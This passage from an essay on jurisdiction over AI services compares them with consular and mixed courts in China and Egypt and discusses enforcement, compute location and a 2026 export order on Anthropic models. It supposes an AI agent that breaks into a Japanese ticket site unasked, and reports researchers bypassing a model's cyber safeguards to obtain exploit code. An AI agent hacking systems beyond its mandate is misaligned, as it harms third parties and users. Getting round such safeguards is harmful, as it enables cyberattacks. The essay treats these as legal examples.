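In 1908 Congress considered a simpler solution, making the court apply California law, but never adopted it. The uncertainty lasted for decades. In June 1926 the American prosecutor in Shanghai telegraphed Washington to ask which law he could use against someone who had thrown a rock through a window, as Ruskola found in the State Department's records.

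### The same problem with state AI laws

A home-state rule for American AI services would raise the question again. The patient in Chile would probably sue for negligence, and American negligence law is mainly state law. Many American rules specific to AI also come from the states. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

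If a developer learned of such an incident on the morning of 1 March 2027, it would have until 4 March to report it under the New York law and until 16 March under the Californian one. A developer subject to both could meet the earlier deadline. But if a treaty referred only to "American law", a Chilean regulator could not tell from it whether a report on 10 March was late.

Modern judges have an advantage over Lobingier, because an American company is connected to at least one state. Many are connected to two, since federal courts deciding whether they can hear a case treat a company as a citizen of both the state that chartered it and the state where its senior officers run it. A treaty could choose the law of the state where the officers run the company. The rights of people in Chile would then change, without Chile's consent, if the company moved its headquarters from San Francisco to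 Austin.

A treaty could instead name particular statutes and fix them as they stood on the day of signature. That would give Chile certainty but recreate the problem of the colonial common law, because rules written for the chatbots of 2026 might not suit what providers offered ten years later.

### When the provider is hard to identify

All five tests depend on there being a clear provider of the service. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download and run, it is much less clear who that is. Suppose a Chinese company publishes such a model, and a stranger in Poland removes its safeguards and offers it to the public under a false name. Someone in Chile then uses it to defraud a pensioner.

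If the developer's nationality decided which law applied, Chinese law would apply to every copy of the model. The developer cannot switch off the Polish copy or see what it does, so holding the developer responsible for that copy under any law would achieve little. It makes more sense to treat the operator as the provider and apply the developer's home law only to what the developer did itself, such as testing the model before release.

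An operator's nationality is useful only if someone can discover it. In the treaty ports, foreigners whose countries had no right to try them came under Chinese jurisdiction, which was a sensible default. Similarly, an operator who could not or would not prove a home state could come under the law of the user's state. Operators would then gain no privilege by hiding their nationality, although the user's state would still have to find them before it could enforce anything.

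An agent that acts for a user in another country raises a different problem. Suppose a woman in Kenya asks an American company's agent to buy concert tickets, and the agent breaks into a Japanese ticket site to get them. The Japanese site could treat her as the defendant, since the agent was working for her, or the company, since it built and runs the agent.

In a similar situation, the American courts in Shanghai had jurisdiction over an American company even when its only representative in China was not American. Jurisdiction depended on the nationality of the principal, the party the representative acted for. Applied strictly to the ticket case, this rule would point to Kenyan law, even though the woman had asked for nothing illegal and could not have predicted the break-in.

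The Japanese site would probably want to sue both the Kenyan and the American defendants. Under the defendant rule, it would have to bring one case in Kenya under Kenyan law and another in the United States under American law. Japanese law would not apply in either case, though both would concern the same few minutes of activity on the site's own server. Each court could blame the defendant in the other case, leaving the site with nothing.

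### Could an AI system work out the law itself?

Some researchers want AI systems to be designed to follow the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a system could comply with the rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing, whether or not those rules legally bind the system. To do this, the system would first have to determine which country's rules would apply to that human.

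Kolt and colleagues describe how an AI system might determine which jurisdiction's law applies. It could use location data, information about the user or the deploying business, and any contract that specified a jurisdiction. It could then look up the relevant rules in a regularly updated database, or developers could put rules about jurisdiction into its standing instructions. Kolt and colleagues also want tests of how accurately systems make these decisions.

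Such a system would have greatly helped the prosecutor with the broken window by finding every American statute on damaging property within seconds. But Lobingier already knew what the Alaskan and District codes provided, and his main problem was deciding which one to use.

The medicines chatbot would be in the same position. It could establish that the patient was in Chile, the pharmacy Brazilian and the company Irish, but none of those facts determines which country's rules on medical advice should prevail. Kolt and colleagues list the candidates, including the places where the servers, developer, deployer, user and other affected people are. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them.

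Who chooses the governing law matters a great deal. If developers wrote the choice into a model's standing instructions, a company could adopt a home-state rule for millions of foreign users without any government's consent. If users could choose, someone who wanted help with something illegal in their own country could get around that law by naming a different country.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states designate the treaties an AI agent must follow. The agent would carry out its instructions unless they required it to break a designated treaty. This is meant to make promises between governments more credible, because a state's agents would refuse to violate treaties the state had signed. The paper focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private companies' agents for later.

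The idea could be extended to commercial services. If Chile and Ireland agreed that Chilean law governed medical advice to people in Chile, the chatbot could apply that rule in every conversation, far more cheaply than a court could. But the two governments have not negotiated such a treaty, so the chatbot cannot yet rely on one. The treaty would also have to settle disputed cases, such as a Chilean travelling in Peru.

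### Is nationality easier to shop for now?

The powers in China could generally hold individuals to their nationality. An American who settled there permanently remained an American, and under an 1868 treaty neither country had to naturalise the other's citizens. Companies were harder to hold to one nationality because their owners could choose where to register them. Most widely used AI services belong to companies, so a home-state rule would rely on the part of the old system that people found easiest to exploit.

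A small AI provider could probably change nationality more easily than a trading firm could in 1900. A trading firm with a new charter still had its warehouse and staff in Shanghai, where the consuls knew who ran it. A chatbot company could register a subsidiary abroad, name it as the provider in its terms of use and carry on as before, perhaps without its users noticing.

The largest AI developers would find it harder to change nationality under a test based on control, or on anything else beyond where a company is registered. They depend on thousands of employees, on investors and on advanced chips, and their present home states would have strong reasons to keep them.

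AI companies now have fairly little to gain from moving, because the EU, South Korea and others apply their laws to foreign services whatever the provider's nationality. A home-state rule would make nationality valuable again, and companies might then choose one as shipowners do. A ship comes mainly under the law of the state where it is registered, and many owners in Greece and Japan register theirs in Liberia or Panama. A small state could offer AI companies light regulation in return for fees, much as the embassies sold their licences, and most of the people harmed would live elsewhere.

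From 1802, the Ottoman government competed with the embassies by issuing its own licences to non-Muslim merchants, which gave them tax reductions and access to a special tribunal in Istanbul. A user state could do something similar today by telling foreign providers exactly which of its rules apply to them and giving them a quick way to settle disputes. If the Egyptian evidence is a guide, this would satisfy providers who mainly want certainty but would not attract those looking for weaker rules.

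## What changes when a service has no fixed physical presence?

Even if everyone agrees on a provider's nationality, it may have nobody in the countries where people use its service. A British merchant in Shanghai had a house and a warehouse there, and a policeman could take him by the arm. This suggests an objection to the whole comparison:

1. Consular jurisdiction depended on foreigners having a physical place in China.
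2. An AI service has no physical presence.
3. A state cannot apply its law to a business that is not physically there.
4. So the consular courts are no guide to AI services.

### The privilege followed the person

Consular jurisdiction attached to people, so the first premise rests on a common mistake when it treats the treaty ports as patches of foreign soil under foreign law. A British missionary deep in the interior had no foreign settlement or police near him, but Chinese officials who arrested him still had to hand him over to a consul. A Chinese shopkeeper did not come under a British judge by renting a shop in the British concession at Tientsin. Buildings mattered in smaller ways, for example when Chinese police wanted to enter one owned by a foreigner, but a Briton who lost his building was still under the jurisdiction of a British court.

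A lack of premises therefore does not rule out the comparison. If nationality was enough to decide whose law applied in 1880, it could be enough for OpenAI in Australia, whether or not the company has an office in Sydney. But the merchant himself had to be in China, and much of the system relied on his presence.

The user state's police already cannot reach a provider abroad, whereas China could have arrested the merchant if it had not agreed to exempt him. A home-state rule would protect the provider from lawsuits, fines and blocking, but would add little protection from arrest. The user state would therefore give up less than China did, though it might give up its only means of enforcement.

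The home state relied on the merchant's presence too. A British judge in Shanghai could send a constable for the defendant, seize his cotton and jail him nearby. If an American court sat in Canberra to try OpenAI over the Medicare breach, most of the engineers and logs would be in San Francisco. Sending a judge abroad to sit near the victim would achieve little, so under a modern home-state rule, the court would probably stay at home.

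That would be much worse for victims. The Chinese creditor in Shanghai could walk to the British court, and even in Hsia's worst case the nearest consulate was 500 miles away. If the patient in Chile who took the chatbot's advice had to sue in Ireland, the court would be more than 6,800 miles away. A video hearing would avoid the flight, but the patient would still need an Irish lawyer.

The port limits also kept foreign merchants away from most of China's people, whereas an AI service can reach users everywhere at once. The American company Anthropic released its Claude model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A user state that wanted a similar limit today would have to set it by use or by number of users. For instance, it might let a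 foreign medical chatbot operate under the law of the chatbot's home country in twenty named hospitals and nowhere else.

### Where the computers are, and who runs them

The second premise is false. An AI service runs on chips in particular buildings, which use electricity from a local grid and connect to the world through cables that come ashore at particular places. The provider's staff live somewhere, and its money is in a bank. Each of these gives some state power over the service, though often not the state where the users are.

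Many governments have encouraged data centres on their own soil to gain that hold. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, checked who runs them. They asked an AI search tool the same question about national computing projects in each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and reviewed every entry. They counted 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States as of the third quarter of 2024, worth $360 billion in total, though some were only planned. They treated a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

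| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% |
| Local company (outside China) | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | About 0% |
| Not known | 53% | 36% |

American companies operated 56 per cent of the investment in projects described as being for AI. Richardson and colleagues then estimated what share of the world's computing power the American government could claim some authority over. They started with an industry estimate that 54 per cent is in the United States and added 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, for a total of 76 per cent.

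The 76 per cent figure is less certain than the 48 per cent figure. The industry estimate comes from a survey of "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, and public information on Chinese projects is limited. American companies run about three quarters of the investment whose operator is known, so their true share could be well above 48 per cent if the sites with unknown operators are similar. But the researchers began with a list of famous cloud companies, which probably made small local operators easier to miss.

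The paper also puts the foreign-operated share of the investment at about 53 per cent, which seems too high because it counts Chinese companies' data centres inside China as foreign. Without those, the share is about 49 per cent.

A government that builds a data centre to escape foreign law can still end up with it being run by an American company, which is subject to the CLOUD Act.

The computers' location is less help in deciding which law governs a particular answer, because a provider can move requests between sites. Suppose a freight clerk in Mombasa uses a Canadian company's chatbot all day for help with customs forms. The company has identical copies of the model in Finland, Iowa and South Korea, and sends requests wherever there is spare capacity. At 8 a.m. the clerk's questions go to Finland. By 1 p.m. Europeans are keeping the Finnish site busy, so her questions go to Iowa, where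 most people are asleep. At 9 p.m. they go to South Korea, where it is the middle of the night.

A clerk in Kenya asks a Canadian company's chatbot for a tariff code at ten past one, when it is running on computers in the United States. The code is wrong, and her firm has to pay a penalty. If the law of the hosting state governed, the firm's claim would come under American law, but the same mistake at breakfast, when the chatbot was running in Finland, would have come under Finnish law. The company, unlike the clerk, can see where each answer is computed, so it could send its riskiest questions to the country with the most lenient law. A user-state rule would apply Kenyan law all day, and a home-state rule would apply Canadian law, so either would be more stable than a rule based on where the computers are.

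Finland could not do much to stop the service either. If it cut the power to the Finnish site, the company could move the clerk's requests within minutes, provided it had enough chips elsewhere.

The supply of chips gives the United States a stronger hold than Finland has. American rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, issued a rule against such arrangements. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop customers getting around the existing restrictions through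 third countries.

The BIS rule on remote access to GPUs applies to chips anywhere in the world and depends on where the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is required when a data centre gives customers from China and other listed countries more than 12 million units of processing performance, roughly the output of 760 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. If a company in Shenzhen rented 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Brazil, neither site would exceed the limit alone, but the combined 1,000 would if the operator had linked the sites.

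Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat works without an American official entering Malaysia, because the operator will want more chips.

### What a user state can reach

A user state without that kind of leverage has to find or create something of the provider's within its borders. Many laws create it by requiring foreign providers to appoint a local representative. The GDPR requires one from many companies that serve Europeans but have no office in the Union. The AI Act requires one from most foreign providers of general-purpose models, and South Korea requires one from the larger foreign AI companies.

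These representatives resemble the Canton guarantors, but most carry far less liability. A GDPR representative mainly keeps records and receives letters, which gives people somewhere to send complaints. Under guidance from the European regulators, it is not liable for the company's breaches.

Brazil got further because it could act against a company's money as well as its representative. In August 2024 X, Elon Musk's social network, closed its Brazilian office in a dispute over court orders to block certain users' accounts. Brazilian law required X to have a legal representative, and when it did not appoint one, a Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block the site. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, Musk's satellite-internet business, and had about 18 million reais transferred from them to the government. By October X had appointed a representative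 and paid fines of 28.6 million reais, about $5 million, and the judge lifted the block. A court could use the same methods against an AI provider.

Governments can abuse these methods. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition group's voting app from their stores in Russia, reportedly after officials had threatened to prosecute their local employees. Consular jurisdiction would have protected foreign employees from that kind of pressure, which is a real argument for some form of exemption. The risk of such pressure also gives providers a reason to keep their staff out of a country.

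**DeepSeek in Italy.** In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and why. The next day the app was unavailable in the Italian Apple and Google stores, according to Reuters' *Italy’s regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection*. The companies then replied that they did not operate in Italy, had withdrawn the app and were not subject to the GDPR, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. On 30 January the authority ordered them to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls their answer "entirely unsatisfactory".

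DeepSeek obeyed only in part. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, found that the app was gone from the stores, but people who had already installed it could keep using it and the website still worked. Apple and Google, like the Canton guarantors, were useful to the regulator because they had business in the country that they wanted to keep, but an app store controls only one way to reach a chatbot.

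The same company was more cooperative in South Korea. In February 2025 it appointed a local agent, conceded that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and suspended new downloads. It resumed them in April after revising its privacy policy. It had no more physical presence in Seoul than in Rome, so presence cannot explain the difference.

OpenAI had also given way to Italy. In March 2023 the same authority became the first Western regulator to block ChatGPT, though only temporarily (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI itself cut off its Italian users, then restored access about a month later with new privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The authority later fined OpenAI 15 million euros, but the fine is weaker evidence of control because OpenAI said it would appeal.

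Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected billions of pictures of faces from the internet, and police forces pay to search them for a match. Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022 for breaking the GDPR. France added 5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with the French order, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to almost 96 million euros. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable, saying it had no office or customers in the European Union. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, and said European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

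Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year for lack of jurisdiction, because the company's customers were foreign police and security bodies. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal decided that British data protection law did cover Clearview and sent the case back.

Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada in 2020 while regulators were investigating it, but it resisted an order from British Columbia to stop collecting faces there. It argued that it could not tell which pictures showed people from the province. A judge upheld the order in 2024. By then, Clearview had agreed to similar limits for Illinois in an American lawsuit.

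American courts have obtained more from Clearview. The company agreed in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gives the people in its pictures a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time.

The Dutch regulator could not simply enforce its fine against Clearview in New York, because American courts generally do not collect other governments' penalties. They are much more willing to enforce a foreign judgment awarding damages to a private person. A Dutch woman who won damages from Clearview in Amsterdam might collect more than the regulator, if the New York court accepted that the Dutch court had jurisdiction over the company. User states that want their law to have effect abroad may do better by letting victims sue than by raising fines.

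The third premise therefore holds for only some companies. Clearview wanted little from the European Union and could ignore it. OpenAI wanted subscribers in Italy, and X wanted its audience in Brazil, so both gave in. A provider's physical presence matters less than what it would lose if the user state shut it out. Small countries therefore have less leverage, since a provider might leave Malta rather than change its product but would be more reluctant to leave the whole European Union.

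### The Claude Fable order

The home state can reach an AI provider directly, as China could once reach the foreign merchants in its ports. The American government used that power in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to withhold two new models from foreigners.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were versions of the same system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received an export-control order signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The order required it to stop all access by foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users'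 nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the order at the time. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) later reported that the reason in Lutnick's letter was a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

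Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous, saying that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control agency, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

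Anthropic thought the order was mistaken about the danger but obeyed it within hours. Clearview has not responded that way to any European regulator.

On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's statement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer, though S&P Global described the change as a partial reversal.

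The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never treated access to a model as an export. In three published opinions, the latest from 2014, it had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. In a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required consultation and notice process. Kessler answered in July that such an order did not need the interagency review that a licence application gets.

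These were all arguments about American law, and American companies and politicians were best placed to make them. Foreign governments had much less influence. The European Commission responded with a warning, reported in Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Axios wrote in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that by October the episode was strengthening Europe's desire for its own AI.

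Italy's order against DeepSeek was only partly effective in Italy, while Washington's order cut off Fable's users in every country. Under the settlement, Anthropic added a filter for all users that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and conceded that it would also block harmless requests more often in routine coding. A programmer in Nairobi got this filter because of a negotiation between an American company and the American government. The home state was already regulating a worldwide service, and no user state had agreed to it.

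The order also shows that a test based on users' nationality can work badly online. It covered a Canadian in Seattle but not an American colleague in the same office. A consul in Shanghai could usually find out which of two such people was his countryman, but Anthropic could not, so an order aimed at foreigners shut out Americans as well. A home-state rule would avoid this problem because it would depend on the provider's nationality rather than the users'.

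A home state's power has a limit too, because it cannot recall open-weight models that people abroad have already downloaded.

The host country stopped the trade at Canton when it wanted a foreigner to obey, but in 2026 the home state stopped the service and the host countries had to wait. A user state that accepted a home-state rule would have withdrawn its own law without any promise that the service would continue. It could sensibly ask for a promise in return, such as three months' notice before a cut-off except in an emergency.

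### Should online space have its own law?

Some lawyers reject the assumption that states should govern online activity as they govern their land. Krishnamurthy, in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, accepts that international law currently allows this, because cables, servers and users are all on some state's territory. But he thinks it gives states too much power. On the prevailing view, a state may disconnect the computers on its soil from the internet, subject to human rights law and any treaties. Foreigners who lose access as a result usually have no legal remedy, so foreign users depend on the government's goodwill. The Fable order, issued after he wrote, is a good example of this problem.

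He mainly disputes the inference that territorial law must govern online space because it runs on physical equipment. Ships are made of materials from the land, and nearly every voyage starts and ends in some state's port, yet states have given the sea its own law because they found a separate law useful. They could do the same for online space, which its users experience as a place even though it consists of machines.

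He proposes borrowing the idea of limited "sovereign rights" from the law of the sea. Within 200 nautical miles of its shore, a coastal state may regulate fishing and arrest a foreign ship that breaks its fishing laws. The state must release the ship promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond, and it normally cannot imprison anyone for the offence. Most other matters on board come under the law of the ship's flag state. Rights can also differ by depth. In parts of the Bay of Bengal, Bangladesh has rights over the seabed while India or Myanmar has rights over the water above it.

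Krishnamurthy writes about the internet in general. For AI services, his idea might mean that a provider's home law would govern most of its conduct, while user states would keep power over a list of subjects such as child safety, medical advice and fraud. That would be a compromise between the home-state and user-state rules.

The analogy has two serious weaknesses. First, a coastal state's powers shrink with distance from the shore, which makes sense because a ship far out at sea usually affects people on land less. A chatbot's effect on its users does not shrink with distance. Bad advice from a computer in Finland is as harmful to a patient in Chile as bad advice from one in Santiago. Second, the harm happens on a state's territory, even though people may experience the internet as a separate place. The Chilean patient takes the dose at home, and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge happened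 in a town in British Columbia.

The law of the sea also relies on physical presence. A coastguard can board a fishing boat and hold it until the owner pays. A user state has no comparable property to seize when a service has no physical presence there, which is why Clearview could leave its fines unpaid.

Krishnamurthy is nevertheless right to reject the argument from equipment, because the location of the servers does not settle whose law should apply. The rule on releasing ships is also worth copying for providers that want to stay in a market. A treaty could require a user state to lift its block on a foreign chatbot once the provider had appointed a representative and paid a deposit large enough to cover likely claims. The provider would get its users back while the case continued, and the user state would have money within its borders to collect if it won.

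## What did the mixed courts settle, and do AI disputes need anything like them?

The defendant rule worked only for people who had a court of their own nationality nearby. In the 1850s and early 1860s, refugees from the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in the Yangtze region, crowded into the foreign-run settlement at Shanghai. They were Chinese subjects, so only a Chinese magistrate could lawfully try them, but the settlement had foreign police and no magistrate. Foreigners from countries without a treaty had no consul with the power to try them. A creditor with debtors of three nationalities had to go to three courts.

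The Shanghai Mixed Court, which opened in 1864, heard cases against Chinese residents and against foreigners whose countries had no treaty with China. The creditor could not use it to sue foreigners who had their own consular courts. The council that ran the settlement had no nationality, so in 1870 the consuls set up another court where people could sue the council, and they elected its judges each year.

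### The Shanghai Mixed Court

The Chinese foreign office founded the Mixed Court with British diplomats. According to Lee's *Law and Local Autonomy at the International Mixed Court of Shanghai* (1990), they gave it a small jurisdiction and placed it inside the Chinese court system, with a right of appeal as far as the emperor. No treaty directly created it. The U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in China (MacMurray)* traces it to an arrangement between Chinese, British and American authorities, which they wrote down as rules in 1869.

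A Chinese magistrate decided the cases under Chinese law. When a foreigner was suing, the consular observer, called the assessor, sat beside the magistrate. Latter, the Shanghai barrister whom Willoughby quotes, thought neither man suited to commercial disputes. The magistrate was a low-ranking official, and the assessor was a junior consular officer chosen for his Chinese rather than his knowledge of law. Sometimes the two disagreed so strongly that the court adjourned. They also sent some cases to a merchant in the same trade, who decided them by the custom of the port. Because the merchants did this in private, their decisions never became rules that other traders could rely on.

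Winning a case was often easier than collecting the money. Motono (2020), in *The Import Sales Contract System in Shanghai 1903–1918*, reconstructs one example from American consular files. A Chinese firm, Yah Chang Tah, had ordered cotton goods from the American Trading Company. A flood damaged the goods in a Shanghai warehouse in September 1905, and the firm neither collected them nor paid. The company sued for 92,181.69 taels. One partner then produced a document showing that the partners had dissolved the firm and destroyed its seals on 12 August 1904. But the firm had stamped a contract with the old seal in December 1904, so the court held the former partners liable. All but one fled, after the court's messengers took a large bribe to warn them. The company collected 6,000 taels, or 6.5 per cent of its claim.

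Western firms resented such cases even more because they could not escape their own debts so easily. When a British firm's Chinese agent bought goods on credit and failed to pay, the firm usually had to pay the seller in full.

The consuls wanted more control over the court, so they proposed that no warrant against a Chinese resident be valid without the senior consul's signature. Chinese merchants feared that the settlement's police could then jail even prominent people immediately. In December 1905 police and court messengers fought in the courtroom over which jail should hold a Chinese woman accused of kidnapping, and ten days later a riot broke out. The court closed for a fortnight. It reopened with the same British assessor, although Shanghai's senior Chinese official had demanded his dismissal, according to the *Directory and Chronicle* (1909). The consuls shelved their proposal.

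The foreign consuls in Shanghai got most of what they wanted in 1911, when a revolution overthrew the Qing dynasty and Chinese authority in the city collapsed. The consuls took over the mixed court, and the foreign authorities now appointed and paid its magistrates. The settlement's police took charge of the jail, served warrants and investigated disputes. Foreign assessors began to sit even in civil cases between two Chinese parties. But the police could not seize property elsewhere in China, so the court still had to ask Chinese district courts to collect from debtors outside the settlement.

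The consuls controlled the court for fifteen years. In 1925 it tried Chinese students, and Lee finds that the trial helped spark the May Thirtieth Movement, a wave of protests against foreign power in China. In August 1926 the consuls agreed to hand the court to the government of Kiangsu, the surrounding province. The *Provisional Agreement for the Rendition of the Shanghai Mixed Court* (U.S. Department of State, 1926) replaced it with a Provisional Court that applied Chinese law under judges whom the province appointed. In criminal cases affecting the settlement's peace, a foreign deputy could watch and record objections, but he needed the judge's permission to question anyone, and the judgment was valid without his agreement.

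Foreigners kept some control over how the court operated. The settlement's police still carried out its orders and ran most of its prisons, though now under the court's supervision. The senior consul recommended the chief clerk, who managed the finances, and the court's president could not dismiss the clerk without the consul's consent. The American minister reported that the new court was due to hold its first session on 4 January 1927 (MacMurray, 1927, *The Minister in China (MacMurray) to the Secretary of State*).

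That March the American consul-general told the authorities in five Chinese cities that he would no longer normally send officials to watch cases Americans brought against Chinese defendants. A footnote in *The Rendition of the International Mixed Court at Shanghai* (1927) adds that he made an exception for the Provisional Court, where Americans probably had most at stake. Foreign deputies continued to sit in Shanghai until a further agreement ended the practice in 1930.

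### Egypt's standing bench

Egypt's mixed courts solved the problem of the creditor with three foreign debtors. Before they opened in 1876, foreigners in Egypt had to sue one another under the defendant rule. An American judge of the Cairo court wrote in the Virginia Quarterly Review in the late 1920s that merchants had preferred to refuse credit altogether rather than depend on laws they did not know.

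After almost a decade of negotiation, fourteen foreign powers agreed to send civil and commercial disputes between people of different nationalities to a single set of Egyptian courts. The creditor could now sue all three debtors together, under one law. A French lawyer in Alexandria had drafted the codes in the summer of 1872, combining French and other European law with local usage. Erpelding (2024) points out in *Colonial-Era Mixed Courts and Post-World War I Mixed Arbitral Tribunals* that he was also counsel to the Suez Canal Company, so foreign business had a sympathetic drafter.

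Two foreigners and an Egyptian heard each case in Cairo, whatever the parties' nationalities. The American judge, who had heard several hundred cases in a year with a Danish colleague, doubted that even one in a thousand involved an American or Scandinavian interest. He described an early American appointee who refused to sit because there was no American case on the list, and who did not last long in Egypt. The refusal would have been more reasonable in Shanghai, where an assessor's role was to look after his own countrymen.

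The courts also had their own bailiffs, who could enforce a judgment without asking a consul. Erpelding estimates that they issued about 50,000 judgments a year between the wars. Their case law helped shape Egypt's civil code of 1948, which other Arab countries later used as a model. Brown (2009), in *The Precarious Life and Slow Death of the Mixed Courts of Egypt*, counts the courts among the first steps Middle Eastern states took to centralise their legal systems. The Shanghai court left no comparable code, although Lee credits it with giving rise to a profession of Chinese lawyers.

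Egypt's mixed courts deserve their better reputation, but some of the praise came from people with a stake in them. The judge in Cairo approvingly quoted Sir Maurice Amos, a former adviser to the Egyptian government, who called them the world's greatest international organism after the Catholic Church. Most of the judges were foreign, and they earned about 50% more than their Egyptian colleagues. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *CfP* (2025), a call for papers on the courts, describes them as products of an unequal order that Egyptians nevertheless used to assert their rights.

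The mixed courts also left most criminal cases to the consuls. In the winter of 1926–27, robbers murdered Solomon Cicurel in his house near Cairo. The police arrested two Italians, a Greek and a local Jewish man who tried to prove that he was Greek too. Italy tried its two nationals at Ancona, where one was sentenced to solitary confinement for life and the other received a lighter sentence. A Greek jury gave the Greek what the American judge called an almost insignificant punishment. An Egyptian court sentenced the fourth man to death. Public anger led to a proposal to give the mixed courts criminal cases. A 1937 treaty widened their criminal powers, and they closed in 1949.

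### How a joint court can replace local justice

The Shanghai court began with limited powers and outgrew them in stages. It was set up because no Chinese court sat in the settlement. It depended on foreign police to bring people before it, and the police came to decide alone whom to prosecute. No treaty fixed the court's limits, so it could widen them through its own procedure, as Lee found. When the Chinese government lost control of the city in 1911, the consuls could take over because they already had assessors, police and jails in place. By the 1920s the Chinese government could not exercise jurisdiction over hundreds of thousands of its own citizens in the settlement.

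Many of those citizens found the court useful. Thousands of Chinese landlords, merchants and bankers took disputes there, and so did the Shanghai magistrate. Local merchants and lawyers wanted Chinese control but also wanted to keep the court's Western-style procedure. Chinese use of the court strengthened it and made it harder for China to build up an alternative in the city.

Egypt's mixed courts had a treaty basis but still expanded their powers. Under the "mixed interest" doctrine, they could hear a dispute between Egyptians if a foreign interest was involved, and in 1880 they applied the doctrine to the Suez Canal Company because foreigners owned shares in it. In an 1876 case, they also claimed the power to set aside Egyptian laws that conflicted with foreigners' economic rights under the treaties. Erpelding argues that the resulting struggle contributed to the fall of Egypt's ruler,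 Ismail, in 1879.

A court that hears only mixed cases must decide which cases are mixed. *The Hidden Treasure Trove of Conflicts of Law* (Theus, 2021) describes a 1949 dispute over the estate of Isaac Toledano, a Jewish resident of Tangier who had become a Spanish citizen. If he was still Moroccan, a rabbinical court would exclude his married daughters from the inheritance. If he was Spanish, the city's mixed court would apply Spanish law and all his children would share it. An appeal court ruled that he was Spanish.

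An AI tribunal could expand in the same way. If it could hear any dispute that involved a foreign AI service, two neighbours in Nairobi might end up before it because one of them had used ChatGPT to draft a lease. As more people used foreign models for ordinary work, the tribunal would take over more of Kenya's everyday cases, even if nobody had intended it to.

### One accident, three defendants

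Suppose a French company runs delivery drones in Kisumu, Kenya. An American provider's AI system plans their routes, using computers in a Dubai data centre operated by an Emirati company. The data centre's cooling fails, and the route updates arrive late. A drone hits a market trader and breaks her arm, costing her $20,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The provider blames the cooling failure, the data-centre operator says the drone should have landed when the updates stopped, and the French company says it was relying on the AI system.

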